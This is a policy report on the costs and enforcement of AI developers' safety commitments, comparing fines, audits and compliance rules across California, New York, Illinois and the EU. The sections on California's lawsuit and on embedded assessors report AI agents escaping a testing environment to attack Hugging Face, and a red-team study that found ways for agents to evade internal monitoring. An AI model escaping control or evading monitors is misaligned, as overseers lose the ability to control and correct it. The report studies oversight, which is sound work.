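None of these sources gives a price for protecting model weights. Developers must spend money on security staff, software and special hardware. Research also slows down, because strict limits on who can use the weights hinder the people improving the model. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks in 2026, partly to protect model weights. At the highest levels of security, the main burden might be waiting for protection that does not yet exist.

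No one has published the cost of delay either, but Anthropic's growth allows a rough estimate. According to Mowshowitz, the company's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. If a six-week delay had set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue for the quarter would have been about 16% lower, or roughly $2.6 billion.

This guess is deliberately high. Customers can keep using existing models during a delay, and some of the growth comes from other sources, such as additional chips. Some of the missed sales may come later. But customers who switch to a competitor might not return, which would make the loss larger. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, which supports the view that falling behind is expensive.

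An involuntary interruption could provide better evidence of what a delay costs. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in response to a US government directive, while its other models stayed available. Daily sales before and after that date would help show how much revenue a developer loses without its best models. They wouldn't give the exact cost of a delay, because losing a model people already use is more disruptive than waiting for a new one.

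OpenAI also published no cost figure when it restricted GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Developers may have good commercial reasons to keep such numbers private, but without them outsiders cannot check a company's claim that a promise has become too expensive to keep.

### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Some compliance costs are almost the same for every company. A small developer has to read the same rules and describe the same kinds of tests as a large one, but has less revenue to pay for the work. In The Future Society's memo, investment in a model rises 33-fold from the smaller size to the larger, while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

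Published percentages vary so much partly because the same compliance cost is a larger share of a cheaper system's budget. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate covers AI systems in general, many of which cost far less than a frontier model. The Future Society used a figure of €330,000 for a quality management system, taken from the European Commission's own assessment. That amount would be 17% of the cost of a €1.9 million project, but less than 0.02% of the cost of the largest model in The Future Society's analysis.

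In Belgium, tax paperwork was also a far heavier burden for the self-employed than for large enterprises. The higher estimate of RAISE Act compliance costs, $283,000, would be 2.8% of annual revenue for an AI developer with revenue of $10 million and 0.06% for one with revenue of $500 million.

Legislators have mostly solved this problem for paperwork by exempting small developers. A law that applies only above a high threshold of training compute reaches few of them anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can train models above such a threshold, once or twice a year, and that these companies can afford regulatory scrutiny. The argument is convincing for now, but it gets weaker as computing gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will eventually include companies with much smaller budgets.

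SB 53 deals with this by adding the revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill. A frontier developer below the threshold does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. With each new model, it has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must still report critical safety incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

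Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would qualify for the lighter rules, even if its model were as dangerous as a large company's. The exemption therefore lowers costs but gives up some oversight. It also doesn't apply to voluntary promises, so a small company that signed the Seoul commitments would still have to write a framework to honor them.

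The thresholds matter less for the promised conduct. The computing needed to run a classifier grows with the number of requests, so the percentage cost may be similar for small and large developers. But designing and training the classifier is closer to a fixed cost. So is protecting model weights, because a government-backed thief is no easier to stop at a start-up than at a large company. Many small developers could afford the paperwork but not this level of security.

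### Costs the companies would have paid anyway

Developers would do much of this work without any commitment. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on testing and would have spent $8 million if it had promised nothing. The promise then adds $2 million to its costs, and the developer would save only that amount by breaking it.

SB 53 states that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Its findings, as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, describe this as "an industry best practice" but add that some developers' reporting was inadequate. The law therefore adds the least cost for companies that already did most of what it requires. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, similarly expected it to require few changes from most developers and mainly to remove the incentive to cut corners.

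A developer that had published little would have more to do. *OmniCompliance-100K* gives the example of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023 with basic information and few details about safety testing. If a law required a full risk report from a company that had published only that much, almost all of the report's cost would be new.

The baseline is harder to identify for voluntary commitments, because today's normal practice partly results from earlier promises. SB 53 may add little cost for a developer that has published system cards since 2023. But if the developer started publishing them because of the White House commitments, those commitments had a cost. An estimate that starts from current practice, as The Future Society's did, measures only the cost of the latest requirement.

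Developers also have commercial reasons to fund part of each safeguard. They have a strong incentive to protect their weights from theft by competitors, so a safety promise adds only the cost of security beyond what that requires. Classifiers may prevent scandals that would put off customers, but if Karnofsky is right about the influence of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company probably built stronger classifiers than it would have without the policy.

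The added cost also changes over time. Before a developer builds a safeguard, it can avoid the whole expense by dropping the promise. Once the safeguard is built, dropping the promise saves only the running costs and the sales lost through refusals. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep its existing safeguards while giving up the promise to pause fits this pattern. Promises that require large investments are therefore most at risk just before the spending begins.

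### The costs compared

The table leaves out the dollar illustrations based on Anthropic's accounts, since they depend on assumptions about how the company uses its computing.

| Cost | Type | Size | Source and method | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with the RAISE Act bill | Mostly administrative | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, or $46,000–$283,000 | Rinehart asked language models; wages from California's economists | Guess |
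| Quarterly reports under the proposed federal rule | Administrative | 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies | US Commerce Department | Official estimate, disputed by industry |
| Documentation and quality management under the draft EU Act | Administrative | €360,000 per model | The Future Society, adapting the European Commission's figures | Rough estimate |
| Outside evaluation under the draft EU Act | Mostly administrative, as a check on compliance | €101,162–€410,201 per model | The Future Society, from assumed fees and salaries | Rough estimate |
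| Extra internal evaluations under the draft EU Act | Substantive | €362,500–€644,042 per model | The Future Society, from assumed staffing | Rough estimate |
| Attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards | Substantive | Thousands of hours | Anthropic's own total | Company figure, with no price |
| Computing for classifiers | Substantive | 23.7% extra in 2025, later about 1% | Anthropic; the first figure comes from token prices | Company estimates |
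| Refusals caused by classifiers | Substantive | 0.38 points more refusals in 2025; later 0.05% of harmless requests | Anthropic, from real traffic | Company measurements |
| Monitoring GPT-6 Astra | Substantive | "Significant" | OpenAI | No amount given |
| Protecting model weights | Substantive | No figure in these sources | None | Unknown |
| Delaying a release | Substantive | No figure in these sources | None | Unknown |
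| Complying with the final SB 53 or EU Code | Both | No figure in these sources | None | Unknown |

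## Audits and penalties for AI developers

The maximum fines in California and New York could discourage a developer from skipping its paperwork, but they are far too small to make it keep a promise that would delay a valuable release. EU fines can be hundreds of times larger. A fine's effect also depends on the chance that somebody finds the breach, which is hard to estimate because most breaches would happen inside the company. Of the three American state laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside assessors in, though on terms the companies agreed to.

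### Who can fine a developer

In California, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on how serious the violation is. The clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported safety incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

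New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Hochul negotiated these figures down from $10 million and $30 million. The new office in the Department of Financial Services is likely, according to the same article, to supervise developers much as the department supervises banks' cybersecurity, with detailed document requests and settlements that require companies to change how they operate. If so, New York will check developers more actively than California does.

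The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, order the company to correct a problem and have the model taken off the market. The Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels for reporting breaches to the Commission: one for the public, one for companies that build products on a model, and a confidential one for people who work with a developer.

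The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). A developer that breaks a promise in the Code risks a fine only if it also violates the Act, because the Commission enforces the Act, not the Code.

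California's vetoed SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required yearly outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the first fine could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The audits might have mattered more than the fines, because they would have given the state a regular way to find breaches.

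### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, the most serious incident since SB 53 took effect, fell outside the law's reporting rules. About 700 agents that had escaped from a testing environment took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which requires reports for a narrow set of incidents, mostly outside evaluations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

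OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported the law only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI's proposal defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges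 that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled.

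The case shows that a developer can face legal action over broken safety assurances even where SB 53 does not apply. But it suggests that detection is difficult. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, the state struggled to get the facts even with legal powers and after a public incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Fines for failing to report incidents can do little about incidents that the developer has not noticed.

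### How large a fine would have to be

A fine removes the average gain from a breach when

F = G / p,

where F is the fine, G is what the developer gains by breaking its commitment, and p is the chance that it has to pay. This is the same reasoning as in the Allingham–Sandmo model of tax evasion. An audit is only the first step towards a fine, so p is lower than the audit probability unless auditors find every breach and the state wins every case. Suppose auditors visit every developer each year and find half of all breaches, and the state wins a fine for half of those. Then p is 25%, and the fine has to be four times the gain.

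The table applies the formula to two gains. The smaller, $100,000, is close to the lower estimate of the annual cost of RAISE Act paperwork if lawyers did it all. The larger, $100 million, is what a developer might gain by skipping promised safeguards that would have delayed a release. This larger gain is less than a twentieth of the deliberately high estimate of $2.6 billion for a six-week delay at Anthropic.

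| Chance of paying the fine | Fine needed for a $100,000 gain | Fine needed for a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 50% | $200,000 | $200 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | $2 million | $2 billion |

California's maximum fine of $1 million is enough to deter the small breach if the developer has at least a 10% chance of paying it. For the large breach, the fine is 1% of the gain even if the developer is certain to pay. The state could seek a separate fine for each violation, but it would have to prove 100 violations to match the gain, or 1,000 if the chance of paying were 10%. A single decision to release a model early is unlikely to involve that many violations.

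The next table compares the maximum fines and shows how likely each fine must be to make a breach unprofitable. It assumes a model that cost $1 billion in computing and a developer with a yearly turnover of $30 billion, a little less than twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine per violation | Chance needed for a $100,000 gain | Chance needed for a $100 million gain |
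|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or RAISE Act (first violation) | $1 million | 10% | Fine too small |
| RAISE Act (later violations) | $3 million | 3.3% | Fine too small |
| SB 1047, vetoed (first violation) | $100 million | 0.1% | 100% |
| SB 1047, vetoed (later violations) | $300 million | 0.03% | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 0.01% | 11% |

These figures assume the largest possible fine, but actual fines may be smaller. California, for example, scales its fines to the severity of the violation. Even the maximum EU fine would be less than a gain of $2.6 billion, though that maximum rises with the company's turnover, unlike California's fixed cap.

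More audits cannot make a breach unprofitable if the fine is smaller than the developer's gain. California would therefore need a higher cap on fines, or some other consequence, before better detection could remove the profit from breaking promises that are expensive to keep. The current cap is high enough for promises that cost little to keep, where the main weakness is detection.

### Costs beyond the fine

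A developer that breaks a promise may lose much more than the fine. The largest legal cost could be a court order. If a court makes the developer surrender its gain as well as pay a fine, the fine needed falls to

F = G(1 − p) / p.

If the court also takes away the profit from a breach, the fine needed to deter a $100 million gain falls from $200 million to $100 million when the chance of having to pay is 50%, but only from $1 billion to $900 million when the chance is 10%. Taking away profits therefore helps most where detection is already likely. It also requires the court to work out how much of a company's profit came from the breach, which would be difficult for something like a skipped safety test.

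An order to stop using a model could cost even more. New York's attorney general can ask for court orders, and the Commission can keep a model off the European market. But these measures may be too drastic for ordinary breaches, as taking a television station off the air is in Braithwaite's example.

Investors could impose a larger penalty than any American state. If a listed developer were worth $500 billion, a 0.1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $500 million. But investors might not sell shares over a broken safety promise. Some would see an early release as good news, and a skipped test might never affect the product. Customers have a clearer reason to care about security failures that put their own data at risk than about skipped tests of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

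Reputation also matters only if people find out which company was responsible for an incident. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly report on critical safety incidents, as Johnson (2025) reported for CalMatters. Anonymity may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but it also removes much of the public pressure that an incident report could create.

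Employees can greatly increase the chance of detecting a breach, since they often know whether a promised test took place. Suppose audits would find 10% of breaches, and an employee would independently report 30%. Together they would uncover 37%, and the fine needed to offset a $100 million gain would fall from $1 billion to about $270 million. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. However, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. Widening that group again would improve detection at little cost.

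### How a compliance review would work

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a large group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's policy of trusting developers to design their own safety practices and then verifying their claims, arguing that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. So far California has done much more to trust developers than to verify their claims. The report also argues that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government is told about serious incidents.

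In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risks low if the developer followed it.

The reviewer first has to turn the framework's general promises into specific points to check. In the earlier example, where a high score on a biology exam triggers outside tests, the reviewer could check whether the developer gave the exam to the final version of the model, recorded the score, hired outside experts and received their results before release. Each point needs its own evidence, such as test logs, contracts and interviews with staff. The reviewer also needs to know when the developer last changed the score that triggers outside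 tests, or it could miss that the developer raised it just in time to avoid them.

Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of such a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also monitoring systems, code and other technical sources |
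| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | No delay | Delay of some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay of some actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would do little to make commitments reliable, because a reviewer who sees only policies and organisation charts cannot tell whether staff ran a test. Kasper and Alm found in the laboratory that ineffective audits lower compliance, and if that also applies to companies, the minimalist version could make compliance worse. The comprehensive version could uncover a skipped test, and the threat of a delay would give the developer a much stronger reason to run the test than a $1 million fine would.

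Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, mainly because research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they anticipate an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, though some may censor themselves. The evidence is reasonable but indirect, since it does not come from AI developers. Several of the researchers work for organisations with an interest in outside scrutiny, including METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the paper names as a possible reviewer.

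Reviews also take time from managers, lawyers and technical staff, and the reviewer's fee rises with the length of the work. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Reviewers could also leak secrets or give thieves another route to them. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. Banks and cloud computing companies already accept outside security reviews, so the need for secrecy is a reason to limit reviewers' access rather than refuse it.

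### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic went further than a yearly review and gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

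OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

In two earlier investigations at OpenAI, the terms of access limited what outside researchers could learn. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined what had happened. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe what the agents did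 but not establish whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

The second investigation was narrower but had deeper access. Two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and reported the results in METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside checks can therefore lead a willing company to fix a problem without a fine.

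Embedded assessors are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. METR can publish what it finds, but it has no power to fine Anthropic or stop a release. Embedded assessors also may not check whether a company kept its promises unless their agreement includes it, because that is a different job from testing whether a model is dangerous.

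The companies that invited assessors may also have the least to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI already had two of the three highest grades in the AI Safety Index, so inviting assessors raises the chance of detection where it was probably already highest. The Illinois audit, by contrast, will reach every large developer the law covers.

### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a cautionary example of commitments without penalties. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers launched it in the late 1980s, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt principles and practices for health, safety and the environment, but faced no explicit sanctions for ignoring them.

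*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions records that American plants had to file. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for plants of their kind. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to make work without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to benefit from the programme's good name.

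The companies chose to join, so the study cannot rule out that members would have done even worse without the programme. But its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a public promise is enough. The study relied on emissions records that all large plants had to file, whether or not they had joined. Researchers have no comparable records for AI developers, so an AI programme could fail in the same way without anybody being able to show it.

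*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep voluntary commitments. It covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

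Regulators did not choose at random which plants to watch, so other differences between the plants may explain part of the result, but the findings suggest that frequent inspection helps more than pressure to sign. For AI, that would favour watching all the leading developers closely over threatening individual companies until they make new promises. Watching competitors may be especially valuable because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly out of concern that they would not be bound by the same rules.

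### Would penalties lead developers to promise less?

The main objection to fining developers for breaking promises they wrote themselves is that they will write weaker ones. Suppose a developer intends to have outsiders test every model but thinks there is a 5% chance that it will miss a test in the rush before a release. If it promises the tests and would certainly be caught missing one, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $50,000, and a $900 million fine adds $45 million. If it promises only to "consider" outside tests, the expected fine is zero, even though it plans to do the same work.

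A higher fine gives developers more reason to keep a promise once they have made it, but also more reason not to make it. This is a serious problem for SB 53, because developers write most of the rules it enforces. The law's $1 million cap on fines limits the problem, because a large developer has little reason to weaken an important promise to avoid a fine that small. Raising the cap without changing anything else could make the problem much worse.

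Some evidence suggests that companies already write their safety commitments with enforcement in mind. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gave OpenAI a defence when critics complained about its missing risk tiers. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither example proves that the companies were cautious because of penalties. Bonta's lawsuit, which treats OpenAI's general assurances about safety as misleading, could also make companies more careful about what they say outside their frameworks.

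The most convincing reply is that the law can set minimum requirements that developers cannot avoid by how they write their frameworks. SB 53 does this only in part, by listing the subjects a framework must cover. Under the EU Code, a developer must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also review whether it has followed its framework, explain any failure and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. The developer still has a lot of discretion over where to set the tiers, but it cannot omit them and comply with the Code.

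Legislators can also make vagueness a violation. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, before the amendments, required developers to describe their duties specifically enough that others could readily determine whether the developers had followed them. A rule like this would work well with audits, because an auditor who could not test a promise would report its wording as a failure. Someone would still have to decide how specific the descriptions must be.

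Lower penalties for honest mistakes would give developers less reason to make vague commitments, without reducing the penalty for deliberate breaches. The clean-air policy that Short and Toffel studied rewarded companies for reporting and correcting their own violations. An AI law could similarly lower the fine for a developer that missed a test but promptly reported the lapse and ran the test before releasing the model. The full fine would then apply mostly to developers that hid a breach or profited from it.

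Some supporters of the current laws think the objection expects too much of those laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If developers have to publish their promises, outsiders can at least see when a developer weakens one. But SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a change, and the model may already be on sale by then. Requiring notice before a weaker promise takes effect would give regulators, customers and employees a chance to object while the developer could still change its mind.

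## Measures that make AI commitments easier to meet

Most of the help available to AI developers reduces paperwork. Templates and laws with matching requirements save staff from writing the same thing several times, but they don't make it cheaper to test a model, secure it or withhold it. Automation could lower some of those costs, and tax credits or government contracts could offset others, though most such measures are still proposals. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these aids leads developers to keep more of their commitments. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first annual report on safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027, and California will publish little official data before that report.

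### Templates and standard forms

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluator METR, is written for an imaginary developer, and any company may copy it. It mainly follows the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, and the November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53. A key shows which passages come from which rules.

A developer can copy some passages and has to complete others. The November version, for example, proposes quick tests each time the effective computing used in training doubles, but the developer has to justify that choice. The August version includes a sample threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights.

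A developer can copy that rule in a minute, but building the security it requires could take years. The template therefore reduces the administrative work of adopting a framework but doesn't make its commitments easier to meet. METR also warns that the text may not fully comply with the law and says it doesn't believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

A free template has not been enough to get every company to publish a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai still had none in June 2026, about ten months after METR released the August version of the template. One company is weak evidence, but this case fits the earlier suggestion that some signatories hold back for reasons other than the effort of writing a framework.

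The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, where companies compile the information the AI Act requires about a model. According to the Commission, the form is for all providers of general-purpose models, whereas the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few that make the most advanced ones. The form makes it easier to describe a model, but it doesn't help developers assess catastrophic risks.

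Signing the Code also makes it easier to show compliance. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. The arrangement resembles cooperative tax programmes, which gave companies more certainty but did not clearly increase the tax they paid.

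The American laws keep the forms short. A critical safety incident report in California needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether the model was in internal use. In all three states, a system card can double as the required transparency report. Illinois also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This is slightly more work for developers and mainly helps outsiders, who can find missing or inconsistent results more easily.

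### How New York's law came to resemble California's

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied the text of SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators then won back a few stricter provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

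The rewrite lowered administrative costs because a developer can now reuse most of its California documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical. But the rewrite also removed duties that had little to do with paperwork. The table compares the version Hochul first signed, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended version, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

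| | As first signed | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Must match the developer's own framework |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such requirement |
| Incidents to report | Include some escapes and failed controls that harm nobody | Mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage |
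| Size at which the main duties apply | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million |

Accounts differ on whether the amendments to New York's law also removed an audit requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a yearly audit among the provisions they removed, but the text Hochul first signed contains no audit clause. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an earlier amendment had already removed it.

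The narrower definition of an incident may matter most. According to the California State Assembly analysis, California's legislature had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and New York copied the narrower definition. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models later fell outside California's reporting rules. New York's original law would plausibly have covered it, because that law included models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, provided the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The original law was also due to take effect 90 days after enactment, months before the attack.

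OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, so the public did not lose much in this case. A less open company might have said nothing.

Some duplication remains. Large developers must file ownership and contact details every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of each regulator's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws' common template effectively a national standard, but warns that developers still have to plan for each state's differences. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether aligning the laws has improved adherence.

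### Letting one rule count for another

SB 53 allows California to accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. A developer must declare that it is using this option. The developer then complies with the state's reporting rule only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates state law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York has a similar provision. In Illinois, a federal standard must also match the state's rules on catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

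These provisions save a developer the small amount of administrative work involved in preparing the same report twice. They also depend on a suitable federal rule, and OpenAI was still asking Congress for national reporting requirements in September 2026.

OpenAI asked California for much more in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to Governor Newsom, proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

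The proposal in Lehane's letter would have treated signing one set of commitments as compliance with another. At least as worded, a developer could have signed the EU Code, ignored it, and remained compliant in California. Californians would also have learned less, because the Code lets companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office without publishing them. Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. That is a good reason for California to accept federal test results, but agreeing to be tested doesn't show that a company has kept its other promises.

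Companies can also combine documents themselves, as OpenAI (2026) did with its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. A company that writes one document for several laws has to meet the strictest rule on each point, so combining documents need not weaken its commitments. But it can cause confusion, as the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers showed.

### Automated compliance

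AI systems may soon do much of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that they will file transparency reports, track legal changes, correspond with regulators, test other models and search for weaknesses in those models' safeguards. Automation could therefore reduce substantive costs that templates do not.

Some compliance work can already be automated. Lehane (2026) reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI's research found AI agents can perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Such an agent should be able to draft a quarterly risk summary, although a person would still have to check it. Developers are also automating more substantive work, as Anthropic's automated red-teaming system shows.

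The institute's paper proposes "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a law until AI has made compliance with it cheap. Its example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports, without permission, the weights of a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model has this ability currently takes a lot of expert work, which a small company might not be able to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test met four conditions:

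- It can tell whether the law covers a model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models outside the law and misses no more than 1% of those inside it.
- Every affected company can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

People would still have plenty to review. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, five of which are dangerous enough for the law to cover. The test would probably find all five, but it could also flag about ten of the other 995, in which case two-thirds of the flagged models would be false alarms.

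Timing is a more serious problem, because the progress that makes compliance cheap also makes models more dangerous, and the paper acknowledges that the danger could come first. It predicts that triggers will encourage companies to build compliance tools, because buyers will need them once the law starts. But a developer that dislikes the law benefits from any delay in creating a suitable test, so the government may have to pay someone else to build one.

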